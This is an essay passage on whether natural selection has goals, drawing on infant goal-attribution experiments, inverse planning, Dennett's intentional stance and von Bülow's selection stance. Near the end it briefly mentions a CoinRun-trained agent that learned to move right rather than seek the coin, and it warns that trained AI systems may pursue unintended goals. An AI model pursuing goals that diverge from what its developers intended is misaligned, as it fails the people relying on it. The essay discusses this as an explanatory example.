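The reason selection hasn't shortened the route is also uncertain. In fewer than 1% of people, the nerve on the right side goes directly to the larynx, because the artery it normally loops under has developed in a different place. Their voices usually work normally, so a direct nerve can work, at least on that side. The obstacle may be a fitness valley, but mutations that move the nerve without disturbing the arteries may also be very rare, or the benefit may be too small to overcome drift.

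### Power and efficiency

Natural selection can be both powerful, as butterflies suggest, and inefficient, as Yudkowsky thinks. Its power depends on how improbable its results are, and its efficiency depends on how much time and how many deaths it takes to reach them.

Kimura estimated that natural selection accumulated $10^8$ bits of genetic information over 500 million years. This is a large total, since an outcome that improbable would occur by chance only once in a number of tries with about 30 million digits. But it averages only a fifth of a bit per year. By Haldane's reckoning, each bit also requires about 690,000 selective deaths in a population of a million.

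*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* says that selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Hundreds of generations is too high a figure for simple changes, since some of the silversides kept at constant temperatures reached a balanced sex ratio within eight generations. But the contrast with programming seems fair for complex organs, because a programmer can change many parts together, while selection depends on a series of useful variants arising.

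How efficient natural selection looks also depends on what an observer counts. Counting only the programmer's afternoon leaves out the hundreds of millions of years it took to evolve a brain capable of programming. *Optimization* suggests instead measuring how much earlier thinking a process needs to get the same result with the same resources or fewer. Natural selection began with none, and Yudkowsky marvels that it works at all. He considers sexual recombination a rare case in which a product of selection improved selection itself, and MacKay's model shows how large that improvement could be.

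No single figure for natural selection's ability would apply to every population. Suppose resistance to a new poison requires a mutation that occurs once in a billion copies of a gene. Among 10 billion bacteria, about ten resistant cells will arise in every generation, and a generation may last less than an hour. A rhinoceros species with 500 members has only 1,000 copies of the gene, so the mutation would take about a million generations to appear. Selection would favour resistance in both species, but if the poison was deadly enough, the rhinoceroses would almost certainly die out before the mutation appeared.

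## How attributing goals to minds compares

People judged each other's aims from their behaviour long before anyone applied the same reasoning to natural selection. Infants seem to do this within their first year. Psychologists have studied it by showing people simple events, changing the circumstances and recording what the viewers expect to happen next. These experiments help identify which parts of the inference carry over to a process without a mind.

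### Triangles in a fight

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. They asked the first 34 viewers to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The other viewer wrote almost entirely about geometry, but she eventually called the large triangle "he".

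The researchers told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, then asked about the shapes' characters and motives. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Thirty-three said the disc went into the rectangle for protection or because the fight frightened it. They agreed less about the cause of the fight, though half said two men were fighting over a woman.

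Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chases" in their own summary of the film because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated. Attributing goals to the shapes shortened the description, as premise 4 requires. But the shapes were pieces of cardboard that someone had moved a short distance between film exposures.

A third group of 44 watched the film backwards, and all but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner escaping from his executioner, and in another, a husband and wife were arguing over a child. People can evidently find goals in movements that only exist because someone reversed a film, so how easily we think of a goal for a system is poor evidence that it has one. A better test would have been to stop the film and ask viewers to predict the next scene.

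The effect also occurs with animations other than the original film. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* reports a test of 32 new colour animations on 66 people, who tended to describe the shapes in social terms.

### A hand and two toys

Infants can't describe what they see, so researchers measure how long they look at things. An infant who sees the same event repeatedly looks at it less and less, which psychologists call *habituation*. If the infant then looks longer at one new event than at another, researchers usually infer that the infant expected that event less.

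Amanda Woodward used this method in 1998 to test what infants notice about a reach. The infants watched a person grasp one of two toys. Once they were looking less, Woodward swapped the toys' positions. The hand then either followed a new path to the old toy or the old path to the new toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the new toy, so they had apparently paid more attention to what the person was reaching for than to where the arm went. Six-month-olds showed the same pattern, and five-month-olds showed it more weakly. The nine-month-olds did not show it when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead.

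Many laboratories have repeated the result. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, 24 infants looked for an average of 9.57 seconds when the hand took the new toy and 7.30 seconds when it took the old one. Nineteen looked longer at the reach for the new toy. If each infant had been equally likely to look longer at either reach, 19 or more would have done so only about 0.3% of the time. But the infants' gaze before the hand arrived did not match what their looking times suggested, so they may have reacted to the reach without having predicted it.

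Switching the toys separates the object from its position, as swapping the feeders does for Toby, the dog that always went to the right. Infants are also sensitive to whether there was a choice. Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon found in 2005 that infants of five and a half months showed no effect if only one object was present at first and a second appeared later. This seems sensible, since a dog in a yard with only bones reveals little about what it likes best.

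*Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* gives two possible explanations for Luo and Baillargeon's result. Infants may not attribute a goal unless they see a choice, or they may attribute one without knowing how the new object compares with the old one. In the paper's experiment, nine-month-olds who were given another sign that the agent had a goal expected it to keep pursuing the old object even when a new one was available. If this is right, infants can attribute a goal to an agent without knowing what it prefers.

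Three-month-olds look equally long at both of Woodward's test events, perhaps because a repeated reach to one toy in one place doesn't reveal whether the person wants the toy or the place. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo (2023) varied either the object or its place and kept the other the same. Three-month-olds inferred that the person was after whichever stayed the same. These infants were too young to reach for and pick up things themselves, so they can't have learned this from their own reaching.

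Switching the toys still leaves an ambiguity. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) note that someone who takes one toy and leaves the other may want the first or be avoiding the second, and that researchers had usually assumed infants would think the person wanted the first. A third toy would help, because a person who is only avoiding the second has no reason to choose the first over the third.

### The missing barrier

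*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether infants expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. Infants watched a cartoon in which a small ball approached a large one, stopped at a barrier between them and went back. The small ball then returned, jumped over the barrier and touched the large ball. A control group saw the same movements, but with the barrier behind the small ball, where it didn't block the path.

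The researchers then removed the barrier. The small ball either made its familiar jump or took a new, straight path to the large ball. Infants usually look longer at whatever is new, but those who had seen the ball clear the barrier looked longer at the old jump, which was now pointless. The control group, which had seen only pointless jumps, looked about equally long at both. Gergely and colleagues concluded that one-year-olds can judge whether an action is a rational way to reach a goal.

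Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, a thesis reviewing this research, reports that the result holds up well in 12-month-olds with puppets, real people and hands. Infants can also work out a missing part of the scene. In one version, a screen hid the space that the ball jumped over. When the experimenters removed the screen and there was no obstacle behind it, 12-month-olds, but not nine-month-olds, looked longer, as if they had assumed that something was there.

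Variety in how something moves seems to help infants see it as having a goal. In one experiment, infants of six and a half months treated a person and a humanoid robot, but not a moving box, as pursuing a goal. In a later experiment, the box went around an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and infants of the same age did treat it as pursuing a goal. Nagel and others used the term "plasticity" for this property of reaching the same end by different routes.

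Wik combined the results of 15 papers covering 1,020 infants between 3 and 15 months old. Infants who had first seen an efficient action looked longer at the inefficient one, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. In the control conditions there was no clear difference. The true effect may be smaller, because researchers seem to have been less likely to publish weak results.

A long look can also have more than one cause. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, analysed 76 studies with 1,899 infants and found that looking times depend separately on how new an event appears and how unexpected it is. The barrier experiment separates these causes better than most, because the action infants should have found unexpected was the one they had already seen many times.

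None of these results requires infants to think about minds. Gergely and colleagues first described their finding as infants taking Dennett's intentional stance, but after criticism, Gergely and Csibra accepted that it would be explained equally well by a simpler account, in which infants connect only an action, an end state and the obstacles between them. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference with the chicken that crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result, while "it wanted to be on the other side" adds a state of the chicken's mind. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) likewise describes infants' reasoning as based on goals. Step 5 of the inference from repeated success requires only this kind of reasoning.

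In applying the barrier test to natural selection, an observer has to know about the obstacles between one design and the next before calling a feature inefficient, because those are the obstacles that constrain selection. Selection would do badly in the test if the observer considered only the finished anatomy. For example, the long detour of a giraffe's laryngeal nerve looks much like the path of a ball that keeps jumping after the barrier has gone.

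### Inferring value from effort

A person who walks a mile for an apple but won't cross the road for a banana probably prefers apples. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants reason this way. They showed infants an animated character that, for one target, jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one, and for the other, jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. The character reached each target equally often and its jumps all took the same time, so the infants could not judge its preference by counting or timing.

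The barriers then disappeared, and the character chose between the two targets, which now took equal effort to reach. If infants had inferred that it preferred the target it had worked harder for, they should have looked longer when it chose the other one. Two more experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and with gaps, in case infants were responding only to the height or length of the jump.

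| What made the action costly | Infants | Looking time when it chose the lower-value target | Looking time when it chose the higher-value target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.41 s | 21.79 s |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.94 s | 27.05 s |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.05 s | 17.47 s |

Each experiment alone gives modest evidence, but all three differences go in the predicted direction, and together they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiments covered only physical effort, and Liu and colleagues left open whether infants would treat risk or the mental effort of planning the same way.

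They explained the results with *inverse planning*, a method that Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out in 2009. The observer assumes that an agent plans by weighing rewards against costs, then infers what it wants from what it does. Predicting what an agent will do from its rewards and costs is easy. If a square is worth 1 to the agent and costs 2 to reach, going there has a utility of −1. If a triangle is worth 5 and costs 3 to reach, going there has a utility of 2, so the agent will probably go to the triangle.

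To see how working backwards operates, suppose that each target is worth either 2 or 4 to the character, and that an observer initially considers these equally likely. Low, medium and high barriers cost 1, 3 and 5. Staying put is worth 0. One common way to allow for occasional mistakes is to set the chance of jumping at

$$P(\text{jump}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R-C)}}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $C$ the cost.

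1. The character jumps the medium barrier for the triangle. It would do this 73% of the time if the triangle were worth 4, but only 27% of the time if it were worth 2. The observer is now 73% confident that the triangle is worth 4.
2. It refuses the high barrier for the triangle. A refusal is a little more likely if the triangle is worth 2 (95%) than if it is worth 4 (73%), so the observer's confidence drops to 68%.
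3. For the square, the character jumps the low barrier and refuses the medium one. The same arithmetic makes the observer 68% confident that the square is worth 2.
4. With both targets at equal cost, the observer averages over the possible values and predicts that the character will choose the triangle 63% of the time.

Four observations have raised the prediction from 50% to 63%, and more would raise it further. Liu and colleagues compared a model of this kind with simpler ones based only on costs, only on rewards, or on particular cues to effort or value. Only the full model accounted for all their results and several earlier ones.

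The method depends on assuming that the agent plans fairly well, as inverse reinforcement learning usually does. Infants apparently start with this assumption.

Inferring how much a mind values a goal from the effort it makes does not carry over to natural selection. Haldane calculated that the number of selective deaths needed to spread an allele depends on how rare the allele is at the start, but not on how useful it is. An observer who treated those deaths as effort would conclude that selection favoured two equally rare alleles equally, even if one was more useful. How fast an allele spreads is a better guide to how strongly selection favours it.

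### Dennett's Mother Nature

Daniel Dennett has argued that people need the intentional stance to understand natural selection. In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, von Bülow (2014) explains the argument and proposes an alternative.

Dennett places a *design stance* between the physical and intentional stances. In this stance, we make predictions about a thing by assuming that it is well suited to some function. An archaeologist who digs up a hammer head, for example, can use the hole to infer the shape of the missing handle's end. The intentional stance becomes useful when a system can change its strategy to suit the circumstances. We can then call its function a desire and describe what it registers about its circumstances as its beliefs.

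Dennett's example is a bird that nests on the ground. When a predator approaches, the bird flutters about as if it had a broken wing, and the predator follows it away from the chicks. The behaviour makes sense because the predator wants to eat the bird but will chase it only if there seems to be a fair chance of catching it, and a bird that appears unable to fly seems catchable. The bird understands none of this. Dennett asks who recognized the reason, and answers that Mother Nature did, "That is to say: nobody." He calls such reasons *free-floating rationales*. He also argues that human purposes ultimately derive from those of natural selection, because selection built human bodies as survival machines for genes.

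Von Bülow agrees that the physical stance would miss these patterns, but thinks that the intentional stance assumes too much. He tries attributing beliefs to Mother Nature, such as that good eyesight helps a certain population survive, or that eyes waste resources in a population that lives in dark caves. Such beliefs explain something only if they can be false, as when someone stops at an empty shop because they wrongly think it is open. According to von Bülow, Mother Nature's beliefs are never false in the long run, since the better variant almost always spreads, so saying that she believed a variant was better adds nothing to saying that it was better.

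He overstates how reliably the better variant spreads, since drift can fix harmful alleles and remove beneficial ones. But the objection to Dennett's view still holds. False beliefs would make selection err in a consistent direction, as a driver with an out-of-date map keeps turning into the same closed street. Drift causes errors in every direction, and these are easier to describe as limits on what selection can do than as mistakes about what works.

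Von Bülow also rejects the design stance for selection. Nobody designed selection, and an observer can't infer the rest of the process from one part, whereas they could infer a hammer's handle from its head. The only evidence that selection has a function is that it regularly has a certain effect, and by that standard everything would have a function.

### The selection stance

Von Bülow's alternative is the *selection stance*, in which an observer assumes that a process keeps filtering a varied set of things by some quality, so that the proportion of better ones grows. The observer doesn't have to attribute beliefs to anything or assume that someone does the selecting. For natural selection, the quality is success at reproducing compared with other members of the population. Anything that improves this success, such as a convincing display of a broken wing, counts as good for that reason.

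Observing which targets are hit again and again isn't enough on its own, because an observer also has to work out what helps with what. To see why a bird's broken-wing display works, we have to think about what the predator wants and believes. Von Bülow accepts this, but says that we are then taking the intentional stance towards animals, not towards the process that selected them. The reasons for a display can be real even if nobody appreciated them at the time.

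The selection stance fits natural selection better than the intentional stance does. Taking it is very close to attributing a preference ordering, which also lets us predict outcomes without mentioning beliefs. But von Bülow admits that his arguments are persuasive at best and that he has not yet made the stance precise. He suggests applying it to antibodies, to learning by reward and punishment and, with some hesitation, to the increase of entropy. The stance may be too broad if it covers entropy, since a gas that spreads through a room hits no narrow target.

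Others object to any talk of preferences, arguing that natural selection is unguided by definition. The word "natural" originally distinguished it from the selection farmers practise when they choose which animals to breed. If somebody were steering the process towards a goal, they say, it would be artificial selection, so goal-directed natural selection is a contradiction in terms.

This rules out a hidden breeder, but not a ranking that predicts which types will increase. The definition of natural selection also probably does not mention guidance at all. A flock of sheep whose farmer keeps only the woolliest rams meets Lewontin's three conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. Minds can take part in natural selection too, as when female widowbirds choose males with long tails, though no widowbird is trying to change the species.

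In 1995 the National Association of Biology Teachers in the United States issued a statement that called evolution "unsupervised" and "impersonal". It removed both words two years later, after the religious scholar Huston Smith and the philosopher Alvin Plantinga objected that science had not established either claim. The theory of evolution clearly doesn't need a supervisor, but whether anything supervises evolution is a separate question.

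### Selection and control

Abram Demski, whose bottle cap example Filan borrowed, thinks "optimization" covers two things. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he describes a *selection* process as one that can try many possibilities, find out how good each is and keep the best. A *control* process gets only one attempt. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course but can follow only one path. *Control vs Selection* compares selection to having a device that can teleport its user to any point and back, so the user can look for a target by visiting one place after another.

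The distinction affects how to count bits of optimization. A selection process tries real options, so an observer can compare its final choice with a random one. The missile's other paths never happen, so the observer has to imagine them and decide how likely each would have been. Demski considers this much more subjective. The friend driving to the airport presents the same problem, since the visitor has to forget the friend's purpose before constructing a baseline.

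Demski classes natural selection as selection because it generates variants and keeps some of them, but the fit is imperfect. In his standard case, trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final result matters. But among side-blotched lizards, the spread of orange males changes which type does best next. Evolution also has no final result, and each variant is an animal that has to survive in the meantime. Demski acknowledges part of this problem and says he remains somewhat confused about the distinction.

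Selection and control often occur together. A chess program has to control a single game, in which it can't take back a move, but it selects each move by examining many possible ones. Natural selection has also produced controllers, such as a plant turning towards the light or a dog finding its water bowl. Both correct their course as they go.

### What a mind adds

A person planning a house can compare several blueprints and reject all but one before construction starts. The search takes place in a model of the world, and only the chosen option has to work in reality. Natural selection has no model, so even the bad options have to be tested on living organisms.

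A mind can succeed at its first attempt in a new situation because it can rule out bad plans before acting on them. Apollo 11 landed two people on the Moon in 1969, the first time anyone had done so. Engineers had tested parts of the system and calculated how the rest would behave, and so rejected most of the designs that would have crashed. A population exposed to a new poison cannot test responses in advance, so it survives only if resistance already exists or arises in time.

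A model also allows foresight. Someone who expects a drought next year can store water now, even though it takes effort and brings no immediate benefit. Selection can produce squirrels that bury nuts every autumn, but only because squirrels that did so in the past left more young. It can't prepare a species for a kind of winter that has never occurred.

Finally, a mind can represent its goal, so new information can change what it does. A driver who learns that the flight leaves from another airport changes route at once. Similarly, the rats that Adams and Dickinson tested pressed a lever less for pellets they had come to dislike. Natural selection has no knowledge to update, so when a useful trait becomes harmful, its frequency falls only as its carriers die or fail to breed.

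Minds don't always use these advantages. Much human and animal behaviour is habit, and much learning is trial and error, which von Bülow counts as a case for the selection stance. The digger wasp that sealed an empty burrow showed less foresight than her neat sequence of actions suggested. To decide whether a particular animal plans, an observer needs to see what it does the first time it meets a situation that is new to both it and its ancestors.

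### What the dog wants and what selection favoured

A dog wants bones, and natural selection favoured whatever spread the genes behind that desire. These claims are about two different systems, and an observer can test them separately. The dog's owner can test the first by offering the dog cheese. A biologist would have to test the second by comparing how many pups bone-loving dogs and indifferent dogs leave.

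A dog's goals can diverge from what selection favored because its tastes evolved in past conditions, when animals that ate fatty, meaty things tended to leave more descendants. Nothing required the dog to care about descendants. Similarly, a program trained on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right end of the level, learned to move right instead of seeking the coin.

Biologists have exposed such gaps with *supernormal stimuli*, artificial objects that provoke a stronger response than the natural ones. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on the parent's bill. Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that the chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers tried to sit on an enormous artificial egg rather than their own.

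People sometimes do the experiment by accident. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base, much like the wing cases of a very large female. A wine bottle of a different brown and without the bumps did not attract them. In the beetles' past, almost everything brown, shiny and bumpy was a female, so males that pursued those features left offspring. The beer bottles had the same features, so the males pursued them too.

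Contraception separates human desires from reproduction in the same way. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and looked after the resulting children reproduced without having to aim at it. Now they can have sex without having children, and in many rich countries women have fewer than two on average. Many people want children, but very few want as many surviving descendants as possible, which for a man would mean donating to every sperm bank that accepted him.

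### Whether humans have departed from selection's target

Some people conclude that humans have abandoned what natural selection built them for. They often offer this as a warning about AI, since a training process that keeps whatever does well in one environment may produce a system that pursues different goals in another.

Others think humans are doing remarkably well by selection's standards, since there are about eight billion people today, compared with perhaps a few million before farming began. One version of this argument holds that selection in the broadest sense favours anything that comes into existence and persists, including catchy ideas and rocks at the bottom of a mountain. On this view, a species with some chance of spreading to other stars would be an outstanding success, even if its members had small families.

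The usual objection to attributing a goal to selection is that the history of life fits many descriptions equally well. Selection may favour copies of DNA, or copies of any molecule that does the same job, or the persistence of anything at all. These outcomes have nearly always coincided, so the record so far doesn't show which description is correct. They would differ if people in the future replaced their DNA with something else, which would be a great success under one description and a total failure under another. A blunter objection is that selection has goals only in the sense that gravity does.

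The first reply is right about "selection in the broadest sense", but natural selection ordinarily requires inheritance, and rocks have no offspring. The size of the human population is also irrelevant, because an allele that halves the number of children its carriers have will become rarer whether there are a million people or eight billion. So population growth isn't evidence that people pursue what selection favours, and their use of contraception is fairly good evidence that they don't.

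Selection has not necessarily stopped working on humans. In 2010 Sean Byars and colleagues analysed decades of records from women in Framingham, Massachusetts, and found that some heritable traits were associated with having more children. They projected that the women's descendants would evolve to be slightly shorter and heavier, and to have their first child slightly earlier.

If some people inherit a stronger wish for children, contraception should make that wish matter more, because sex alone no longer produces children. But the change would be slow. Suppose 1% of the population carries an allele that gives them 10% more children than other people. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, two or three generations ago. In two generations, the carriers' share would rise from 1% to only about 1.2%. Reaching half would take about 48 generations, or well over a thousand years. By then,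 the conditions that gave the allele its advantage might have changed again.
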